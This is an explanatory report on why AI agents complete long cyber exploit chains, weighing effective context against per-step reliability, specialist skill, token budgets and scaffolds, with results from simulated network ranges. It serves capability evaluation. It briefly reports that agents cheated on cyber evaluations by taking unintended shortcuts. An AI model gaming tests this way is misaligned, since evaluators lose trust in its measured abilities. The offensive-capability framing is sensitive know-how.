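# Do language models carry out long exploit chains because of larger effective context, or for other reasons?

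## Exploit chains, context and the question between them

An exploit chain is a sequence of steps in an attack on a computer system. Each step uses access or information gained in earlier steps, and the last one gives the attacker control of a program or network. Skilled people have built such chains for decades, but language models could not do so reliably until 2026, when some began to complete attacks with dozens of dependent steps.

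One proposed explanation is that newer models can use more information at once. A long attack produces a lot of text, and a model that loses an early finding cannot use it later. Other possible explanations are greater skill at each step, more computation, persistence, and better software and tools around the model. Comparing these explanations requires distinguishing the several quantities that "context" can mean, because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

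### Two forms of exploit chain

One form of exploit chain stays inside a single program. It starts from a flaw, usually a programming mistake that makes the program misbehave on certain input. Triggering the flaw typically gives the attacker an exploit primitive, which is a limited, reusable ability such as reading a part of memory that should be out of reach. Triggering the flaw seldom gives control of the program, so the attacker combines primitives to gain it.

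*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why one flaw is rarely enough. A modern operating system places its code and data at random positions in memory, so an attacker who can only write to memory doesn't know where to write. A separate flaw that allows reading can reveal those positions. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its researchers report nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three and sometimes four flaws into a working exploit against the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare describes its own trials with the model, likewise says that a real attack "rarely uses one bug".

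Chaining four flaws takes more than four steps. Cloudflare describes the model writing a test program, running it, reading the failure, adjusting its hypothesis and trying again. Each attempt produces text that a later attempt may need.

In the other form of chain, an attacker moves through a network of machines. The attacker finds a service that responds, obtains credentials from it (a password or an access key), uses them to reach the next machine, and repeats the process there. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours to weeks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step range.

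Memory matters when an attacker finds something long before it is useful. Suppose an attacker is inside the network of a company that runs garden centres. At step 3 it opens a shared staff folder and finds a note with the password for an old delivery-booking system, but has nowhere to use it yet. It spends the next sixteen steps on the tills, the staff rota and an archive of old mail, and most of them yield little. At step 20 it reaches the machine that handles deliveries and logs in with the password from step 3. Without that note, the attack would stop there, even if every other step had gone well.

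### How an agent runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's tools, keeps its history and controls when it continues or stops. The model and its scaffold together are called an agent.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a loop, and agents that attack computer systems run in much the same way. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task and instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the text, and sends the whole text back. The model's past work therefore reaches it mainly as text that it rereads.

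One such round is a turn. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026), a study of agents that build exploits, counts every model response as one turn and allows up to 2,000 of them in a run. Bolin uses the same word for the whole stretch from a user's request to the final answer, which may contain hundreds of tool calls. Turn counts from different sources are therefore comparable only if the sources define the word the same way.

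Models process text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at one step. The history grows with every turn, so a long run will eventually reach that maximum. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary so that the run can continue. Kang and colleagues tested two models that accept up to a million tokens. When the input reached 850,000 tokens, the model summarized its history under five headings: verified findings, the state of the environment and files, capabilities achieved, failed attempts, and what remained to do. The scaffold then restarted the model with only the task and the summary, but left in place any files the agent had saved on the test machine.

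*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that compaction loses information by design. In one of the paper's tests, the first summary dropped, on average, about a third of the task's rules against cheating. Outsiders also cannot always inspect what is kept. Bolin explains that Codex now replaces the old history with a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item that carries the earlier conversation forward but that users cannot read.

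In the garden-centre attack, then, the password could survive until step 20 in three places:

- **The working context.** This is the text actually in front of the model at a given step. The note may still be there, word for word.
- **A summary.** The password survives here only if the model, when it compacted the history, gave a line to a password that had no known use.
- **A file.** This is a form of external memory: files, databases or notes outside the working context. The agent must have written the password down at step 3, and it must open the file again at step 20.

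The agent can also go back to the staff folder, which probably still exists, and find the password again, though this takes longer.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each step takes ten turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The sixteen steps between finding the password and needing it then produce 320,000 tokens. An agent with a 200,000-token context window must have compacted its history at least once by then, while one with a million-token window can still have the original note in view. This is the context explanation in its simplest form. But even with the note in view, the model may overlook it or fail to connect an old booking password with the machine that now requires one. The second failure looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of memory.

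### Context window, working context, effective context and token budget

A model's context window is fixed, but the scaffold can keep the working context in a particular run far below that limit. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, caps the working context at 32,000 tokens and allows up to three compactions per run. It compares this with a 128,000-token setting without compaction.

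Effective context is how much of the working context a model can use reliably for the task. It is often less than the context window and much harder to determine, because it depends on what the model has to do with the text. For example, picking one distinctive password out of a long history is easier than noticing that two unremarkable log entries, 100,000 tokens apart, concern the same machine. According to the context explanation, longer exploit chains come from larger effective context.

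The token budget is a different kind of quantity altogether. It is the total number of tokens that a run may process over all its steps, and it can far exceed the window. Suppose an agent works with a history of 200,000 tokens, re-reads all of it at every turn, and has a budget that counts re-read text. Then:

500 turns × 200,000 tokens per turn = 100,000,000 tokens

AISI set a budget of 100 million tokens for its cyber ranges, but in this example the model never has more than 200,000 tokens to work from at once. A larger working context uses up the budget in fewer turns. The budget would last for 3,125 turns at a working context of 32,000 tokens, or about 117 turns at 850,000.

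A real history starts small and grows, which changes the calculation somewhat. If each turn adds *g* tokens, then after *T* turns the agent has read *g* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens. At 400 tokens a turn, the history reaches 200,000 tokens at turn 500, and the running total is about 50 million. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, a point Bolin also makes about the data that Codex sends. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which means reusing computation from earlier calls. Caching doesn't change how much text is in the model's context, and it works only while the beginning of the text stays identical. Compaction rewrites the text from near the beginning, so less of the cache can be reused. This is consistent with *You don't need long context* (2026), where agents with smaller windows generally consumed more new input tokens and fewer cached ones.

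How often a run fills its context window depends on whether its token budget counts re-read text. If the budget counted only new text, a run of 100 million tokens would fill a 200,000-token window 500 times and need compaction repeatedly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of 50 million "total tokens" without stating whether that total includes re-read text. AISI explains that it used compaction to let models keep track of more history "within a fixed context window", so under either counting rule it enlarged the budget but not the window. Higher success at a larger budget is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a larger context was the cause.

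### Where the question comes from

The answer matters for forecasting. If larger effective context is the main cause of longer exploit chains, tests of long-context ability would help predict attack capability. A typical test hides facts in a long document and asks the model about them. Such tests are cheap and harmless, and a laboratory could run them well before anyone built a cyber range. If context is not the main cause, the tests would mislead, because a model with a mediocre score might still get through a network with the help of good notes, and a model with an excellent score might stall at the first difficult exploit.

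Evaluators also need to know which settings to vary. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a difference large enough to change a judgement about risk. Experiments that vary only the token budget cannot show whether a larger context window would have the same effect.

The clearest published statement of something like the context explanation comes from OpenAI. In November 2025 the company released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model did significantly better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws in web applications "due to its ability to extend its work across multiple context windows". OpenAI reasons that most cyber challenges require an agent to explore many paths, and that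 the commands it runs produce long logs that quickly fill the window. In OpenAI's tests, the model could use up to ten windows, and it passed two simulated network attacks that GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 had all failed. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) repeated the claim a day later. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published that December, lists both better long-running work through compaction and stronger cybersecurity capabilities, but does not present one as the cause of the other.

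OpenAI's claim differs somewhat from the context explanation, because a model that works across ten windows by compaction does not have more text in its context at any one turn. The model may have become better at writing summaries and resuming from them, or it may just have had the chance to keep working. The evidence is also thin, since the system card contains no comparison of the same model on the same cyber tasks with and without compaction.

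The closest available comparison comes from Irregular, an outside security-testing firm that did not make full use of compaction. In its tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while the older GPT-5 solved 17, 11 and 1. If OpenAI's account is right, the new model's advantage should disappear without full compaction, as it did here. But the results would look the same if the new model were no better at Irregular's particular challenges. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tried compaction with the new model on its own, more general tasks and found no significant improvement over its usual scaffold.

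Other sources mention the idea in passing, usually as one item in a list. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which lists "losing track of operational state" as one reason long attacks failed, along with irrelevant commands and failure to recover from simple errors. AISI cites state tracking, recovery from failures and long-horizon planning to explain why older models gained little from extra budget. Cloudflare warns that when a single agent searches a large code base, its context window fills and compaction may discard "earlier findings that would have mattered". *What is Mythos and why it matters for software security*, from the security vendor Endor Labs, credits Mythos with keeping context over long sessions, trying several approaches and building on partial findings.

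Other explanations leave context out. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's abilities to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". SANS, a security-training organisation, credits the scaffold, or harness, for the discovery of ten unknown flaws in the Chrome browser by a different, mid-tier model.

Supporters of the context explanation appear to have given it no more than a paragraph each, and they tend to conflate three things: a larger window, better use of the text inside it, and the ability to continue after the window is full. Strictly, only the second is effective context. In that sense, the claim is that newer models complete longer chains because, when choosing each step, they can reliably use more of what they found earlier.

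## What each explanation predicts

The context explanation predicts that a model with a larger effective context will fail partway through fewer exploit chains. Some steps in a chain require facts that the agent found much earlier, and models use such facts less reliably as their input gets longer, especially when the facts are scattered or conflict with one another.

A long chain doesn't necessarily require much effective context. If every machine in a network yields the password for the next one, an agent can get through thirty machines while remembering only the latest password. In the garden-centre attack, however, the agent has to remember the password from step 3 until it first needs it at step 20. The context explanation is most plausible for chains in which many steps depend on information from much earlier, and a chain's length isn't enough to tell how many do.

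### How researchers measure effective context

Early work showed that models use long texts unevenly. Liu and colleagues found in 2024, as *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) recounts, that models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 answered best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input. Accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, though three Llama models lost more than 25 points and one model lost nothing. These results show that the weakness exists, but most of the models tested are now old, so it is unclear how much of it remains.

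Recent models score almost perfectly on the simplest test, which is to find one distinctive sentence in a long text, so it no longer distinguishes between them. MRCR is harder because it contains look-alikes. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test in which the model reads a long conversation where the same request occurs several times, and must retrieve one particular instance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the version with eight look-alikes. With 512,000 to 1 million tokens of text, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 96.3%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. With half as much text, they scored 100% and 91.5%.

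Other tests require the model to combine many facts. GraphWalks fills the context window with connections between randomly named points, and the model must follow them outward from a given start. An intruder does something similar when working out which machine leads to which. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on texts of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4. Outsiders can't fully reproduce these figures because half the problems exceed the million-token limit of Anthropic's public service, according to *Section 6* of the same summary.

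Another kind of test uses values that change. *Counting-Stars*, one of the benchmarks in *You don't need long context*, scatters 32 marked numbers through a text. In one variant, the text gives wrong numbers and later corrects them, so the model must report the corrected numbers and ignore the nearby mistakes. An attacker faces the same problem when an administrator changes a password halfway through the attack, because the history then contains both the old and new passwords.

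Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, brought several kinds of test together. They measured 26 models on eight abilities, seven of them at a range of lengths up to 1 million tokens. For each of these seven abilities they averaged the score *s* over the lengths ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ as follows:

average score = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × [*s*(ℓᵢ) + *s*(ℓᵢ₊₁)] / 2, divided by (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

Each length is double the one before, so the stretch from 512,000 to 1 million tokens carries about half the weight. When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, the models' overall scores fell by 24.3% on average. The loss was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Some of the steepest losses may reflect a small context window rather than poor use of a large one, because the testing software cut out the middle of any text too long for a model to accept.

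The abilities also declined at different rates. Over the longer range, GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples in its input, but its retrieval score dropped from 88 to 47. A bigger problem for the context explanation is that a model's rank in retrieval was almost unrelated to its rank in understanding code (correlation 0.07). An agent that builds exploits spends much of its time reading code, so a retrieval test might predict little about how well it performs.

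Effective context therefore has no single value, even for one model. The website CodingFleet reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR at a million tokens. That is about twice its score on GraphWalks.

Length may not be the main difficulty. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested whether models could find a fact surrounded by either neutral text or statements in the same format as the answer. With neutral text, four of the five models kept an accuracy of at least 0.97 up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them up to 32,000. Over 126,473 trials, the share of a model's attention on the right fact explained 35 to 58% of the variation in its losses, while length explained 2 to 8%.

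Earlier work by Du and colleagues (2025) found that length alone hurts performance, even when the extra tokens are blank or masked from the model. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* disputes this interpretation. In its retrieval task, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The experiments stop at 32,000 tokens, and a long attack can produce many times that. Still, the history of an attack is full of near-duplicates, such as similar machine names, repeated error messages and credentials that work in one place but not another. If these cause the trouble, a short, tidy history may help an agent more than a large context window.

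### What else could lengthen a chain

A model could also complete longer chains because it makes fewer slips at each step, such as mistyping a command or misreading the output. Specialist skill is a separate explanation, since even a very careful model will get stuck if it doesn't know how to turn a particular flaw into control of a program.

Models may also differ in how they respond to failure. A model that recovers well detects that an attempt failed, identifies the cause and tries something else. A persistent model keeps working where another would report that the task is finished or impossible. Persistence helps little without recovery, because an agent can repeat the same mistake for hours. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that METR attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to reliability and error recovery, not to reasoning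 or tool use alone.

Some explanations place the cause outside the model. A larger token budget gives the same model more attempts. A better scaffold can keep the model from stopping early, divide the work, or save earlier findings in external memory. In these cases, the model may be no more capable than before.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that a chain has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and that one failure ends the attack. The probability of completing the chain is then:

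chain success = *p*ⁿ

For a chain of 32 steps:

0.95³² ≈ 0.194  
0.98³² ≈ 0.524  
0.99³² ≈ 0.725

Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate of the whole chain from about 19% to almost 73%, even if the model's memory stays the same. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps and one that succeeds at 99% would score similarly on a test of single steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the chain length *H* at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

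*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If *s*, the chance of completing the whole chain, is set at 50%, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps can manage about 14 steps. At 98% it can manage 35, at 99% 69, and at 99.9% 693. An apparently sudden jump from ten steps to thirty therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the model. This is the main reason not to treat the arrival of long exploit chains by itself as evidence for the context explanation.

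Real attacks do not satisfy the formula's assumptions. For example, an agent can often retry a failed step. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps on a given attempt completes a 32-step chain less than 0.1% of the time if it gets one attempt per step. With three independent attempts per step, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and it completes the chain about 77% of the time. This somewhat overestimates the agent's chances, because it must be able to tell that an attempt failed, and if it has misunderstood the target, all three attempts may fail for the same reason. A failed attempt can also crash the program or alert a defender.

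There may also be several routes to the same point in the network. An agent that can't use the old booking password might find a newer one on the tills. A failed step is therefore less likely to end the attack than the formula implies. The "number of steps" is also slightly artificial, since two successful attacks on the same network may take different steps.

Unequal steps have the opposite effect. A chain might have 31 easy steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and one hard step with a 30% chance. The average is 97.7%, which would give a 48% chance of finishing under the formula. The actual chance is about 29%, because the chain can't succeed more often than its hard step. Perfecting the easy steps would raise it by only one point, whereas doubling the success rate on the hard step would double the chain's. Specialist skill matters most in a chain of this kind.

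The context explanation fits into the same arithmetic. Let *a* be the probability that the model performs a step correctly when it has the facts it needs. Let *m* be the probability that it has and uses an old fact when a step requires one, and let *k* be the number of such steps. Then:

chain success = *a*ⁿ × *m*ᵏ

Suppose that *n* is 32 and *a* is 0.99, and that a new model raises *m* from 0.80 to 0.95. If only one step requires an old fact (*k* = 1), chain success rises from 58% to 69%. If eight steps do (*k* = 8), it rises from 12% to 48%. These numbers are invented and only illustrative, but larger effective context can explain a big improvement only if *k* is fairly large and older models had a low *m*. The disagreement is therefore about those two values, and neither can be determined from the chain success rate alone.

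### Experiments on long tasks outside security

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a long history from the effect of past mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main comparison, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15.

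The researchers then rewrote the history so that every earlier answer was correct in some runs and a chosen share was wrong in others. Any decline with a fully correct history must come from something other than the model's own mistakes, most obviously the amount of text. Smaller models did decline in this condition, but the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, remained almost perfect at turn 100. When the history contained errors, even the largest models made more new ones, and their error rate rose with the share of errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

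Self-conditioning comes from the quality of the earlier text, not its length, but it looks like a context problem because performance gets worse as the run gets longer and removing old text helps. It may be less of a problem for current models. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before answering, did not self-condition even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a related test in which models handled many words in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Those figures are from 2025, and the task involved far less text and far fewer possible actions than a network attack.

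Later experiments suggest that writing things down helps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) breaks the calculation of an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint, into 196 dependent tool calls, each of which requires the exact state left by earlier ones. The paper presents its result as evidence against both the pessimistic *p*ⁿ prediction and the idea that long transcripts inevitably degrade performance. It made the arithmetic reliable partly by sampling several answers to each basic operation and comparing them, which uses extra tokens to raise *p*. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the model in that work sometimes lost track of which round it was in because nothing stated the number. In its own experiments, models that wrote out a counter did not lose count.

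Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on artificial tasks such as keeping account balances. In one condition, the model received one instruction per turn and kept its full history. A second condition shortened the history, and a third gave all the instructions in one message. Success fell fastest with the shortened history, where each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the full history and 0.40 for the single message. Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, drives the decline.

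That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Shortening the history also removed information, and the context explanation predicts that a model will do worse without old facts it needs. The results are more useful as a check on the compounding formula. Its general shape fitted 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, so *p* was not constant. Mittal's projections are harder to accept, because the paper gives a success rate of 42% for eight steps, while the formula gives about 2% at the stated average reliability of 0.61 per step.

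Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found almost the reverse for instructions. Gamage gave 12 models formatting rules early in a conversation and later checked whether they still followed them. The number of tokens predicted failure, but the number of turns did not. Yet replacing distracting tool descriptions with neutral text of similar length removed between 62% and 100% of their harmful effect in the two models tested. This agrees with the evidence that competing content matters more than the amount of text.

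Gamage's results also show that such failures can be selective. Without any added tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included a reference number required by the same document. However, obeying a prohibition differs from using a password found earlier, and the conversations reached only about 35,000 tokens.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that web agents that succeeded at 40 to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when researchers embedded the same tasks in a longer history, although the necessary information was still in the context window. This is close to what the context explanation predicts. The same review describes coding agents that reread files and repeated failed tool calls as conversations grew, but poor error recovery might explain this equally well.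 A smaller working context can even help an agent built on a model that handles long text badly. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of website coding over many turns, one of Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose from 42.0 to 47.8 when the context limit fell from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens.

*You don't need long context* tested stronger models on six sets of long tasks, including coding, research questions and customer service. Its software summarised the history often enough to keep the working context below limits that ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Compared with using the full history, this changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. If exploit chains behaved like these tasks, these results would be strong evidence against the context explanation.

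One reason for caution is that many of the runs were short. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with a full history never exceeded 18,000 tokens, so a limit of 48,000 made no difference to them. But this objection does not apply to the most extreme condition, in which the model took one action, updated a short description of the situation and began again with only that description and the task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.8% in this condition and 47.2% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse in this condition, scoring 84.3% compared with 87.6% with its full history.

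A better objection concerns whether an agent can recover details it has forgotten. If the detail is in a repository, the agent can reopen the file. The paper's counterexample is an agent that tosses coins and must later report a particular toss. If a summary has dropped the result, tossing again won't recover it, although a searchable record would. Some findings in an attack can be obtained again, but others can't. For example, an agent may have only one chance to read a memory address from a running program, and the address may become useless when the program restarts.

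Results from other fields can therefore suggest what to expect in security, but they can't settle the question. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which diagnoses how agents fail on long tasks, also stresses that behaviour over long runs depends on the domain.

### Why newer models cannot settle the question

The obvious test is to compare older and newer models, and better long-context scores often do go with longer chains. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on the longest MRCR texts rose by 22.5 points. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, rose by 21.5 points, from 78.5% to 100%.

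However, nearly everything else improved too. In OpenAI's results, Astra's score on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) rose from 55.9% to 88.0%, and its score on scientific command-line tasks rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. Developers train each generation on more data and with new methods, and they improve long-context use, coding and security skill together. Any two of these scores would therefore correlate even if neither ability affected the other. The same problem applies to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that a cybersecurity score rose from 61.7% to 76.3% in one version, while a score for simulated robotics rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Better robotics skill is not a plausible explanation for the cybersecurity gain, and the comparison includes no long-context score.

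Scaffolds change along with models. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search the earlier ones. A difference between Astra and its predecessor in Codex could therefore come from that feature. The simplest form of one rival explanation, that newer models do better because they write more, looks weaker after this release. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, Astra scored 42.4% against its predecessor's 30.3% while producing far fewer output tokens.

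Cases in which abilities change separately are more informative. According to CodingFleet, Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2% on the long MRCR test, less than half the score of the older Opus 4.6, even though both accept a million tokens. If Opus 4.7 still completed longer exploit chains, better retrieval could not be the reason. CodingFleet reports 74.0% for GPT-5.5, almost the same as OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that pair is also a natural comparison. CodingFleet is a secondary source, and its settings may differ from OpenAI's, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

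### What should happen in each experiment

Experiments on a single model avoid most of this confusion. Cutting the context window while keeping the token budget fixed changes how much text the model can process at once but not its skills. If performance doesn't drop, though, the chain may not have needed the old facts, or the agent may have recovered them from files.

When context is summarised rather than cut, the model selects what to keep, so the result depends partly on how well it selects. Comparing models on the same scaffold rules out differences between scaffolds, but not the general improvement between model generations. A larger budget allows retries, makes persistence more useful and gives the model time to rediscover information it has lost.

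The explanations also predict failures at different steps. If effective context is the cause, failures should cluster at steps that need facts from much earlier in the chain, and reminding the agent of those facts should fix them. If specialist skill is the cause, models should fail at the same kinds of difficult step with or without reminders. Each row of the table assumes that the named explanation is the main one and that other conditions stay the same.

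| Main cause of longer chains | If the window is cut | If history is summarised | If the scaffold is fixed and the model changed | If the token budget grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger effective context | More chains fail, mostly at steps that need old facts | Chains fail where the summary omits a needed fact | Models that use long text better get further, even at equal skill | Little gain once the history exceeds what the model can use |
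| Reliability per step | Little change | Little change | Models with fewer slips get further at every stage | Some gain, because the agent can repeat failed steps |
| Specialist skill | Little change | Little change | Models differ in which hard steps they can pass | Gains stop at the first step the model cannot perform |
| Recovery and persistence | Little change, unless the agent forgets what it has tried | Some repeated mistakes if the summary omits failed attempts | Models that change approach and keep working get further | Large gains for persistent models, few for those that stop early |
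| Token budget | Little change if the total budget stays the same | Gains if summarising lets the run continue | Models perform alike at equal budgets | Steady gains for the same model |
| Scaffold and external memory | Little change if the agent keeps good notes | Little change if the full record remains searchable | Models perform alike, but changing the scaffold matters | Gains only if the scaffold lets the agent continue productively |

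## The UK AI Security Institute's network attack tests

AISI and its partners have run at least 13 models on the same simulated company network, so the results show how far different models get under broadly similar conditions. The network, a cyber range called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, from an initial survey to full control of the network. The agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

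The range is easier than most real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also made sure the attack can be completed. These conditions affect what we can infer from the results about why models complete long chains. An agent can repeat a failed step as often as its budget allows, so retries help more here than on a network where a defender might notice the first attempt.

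### Results on the range

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, 16 steps, and finished no runs. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot) of Mythos Preview. It finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

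The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed that range before, which includes systems that control industrial equipment. The first version got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure doesn't show how well it could attack the industrial part.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have done less well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A month later, AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, jointly tested Kimi K3. It finished 1 of 10 runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*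 (2026) also reports that the most capable US models, which it doesn't name, averaged 28.5 steps, and that the best two finished 6 and 7 of their 10 runs. These appear to be AISI's latest published range results.

Ten runs per model is a small sample. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 finished runs, in either direction, would occur by chance about 37% of the time. For some older models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, only five runs went to 100 million tokens. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent skips part of the network through a shortcut the designers didn't intend, its step count overstates the length of the chain it can build.

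### What the step counts imply

The compounding formula shows how small a difference between models could lie behind these results. If all 32 steps are equally difficult and independent, the success rate per step is the 32nd root of the finishing rate:

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963  
0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

So the newer checkpoint would need to fail at 1.6% of steps, compared with 3.7% for the earlier one. Almost any of the proposed causes could produce a change of that size. The estimates are also rough, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true finishing rate from about 7% to 65%, or a failure rate per step from 8.1% down to 1.3%.

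The average number of steps offers a check on the formula. If a run ends at its first failed step, the expected number of completed steps is:

average steps = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*)

This can be solved for *p*, and *p*³² then gives the finishing rate that the average implies.

| Model | Average steps | Finishing rate implied by the average | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
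| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 8% | 0 of 10 |

The formula predicts about 10 finished runs out of 40, but there were only 4. Chance could explain the gap, but it is more likely that the risk of failure was higher in the later part of the network than in the earlier part. Later steps may be harder, or the agent may have lost findings it needed by then or used up its budget. The step counts are consistent with all three explanations.

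GLM-5.2's results are consistent with either explanation. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6. On the range, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If the narrow tasks covered every skill the range requires, the stall would suggest a weakness that appears only in long runs, such as poor memory or error recovery. But a single step that GLM-5.2 couldn't perform would produce the same curve. AISI says the curves can't show whether a model lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

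Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, relay a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about a simulated attack on a company network. Models did much worse on tasks that were rare in their training data, such as reverse engineering, and when they had to keep several processes running in parallel. The first difficulty looks like a lack of specialist skill. The second could involve context, because the agent must remember what each process is doing, but it could equally be a planning problem.

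### The budget study

AISI and the security-testing firm Irregular tested whether models do better when they can work for longer. Both organisations ran part of their private task collections on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method.

Success rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but newer models kept improving for longer. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no solution until the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget *B*:

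success rate ≈ *α* + *β* log₂(*B*)

Here *α* sets the starting level and *β* is the gain from each doubling. In AISI's example, a model improves from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, so *β* is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt. This pattern can hold only over a limited range, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

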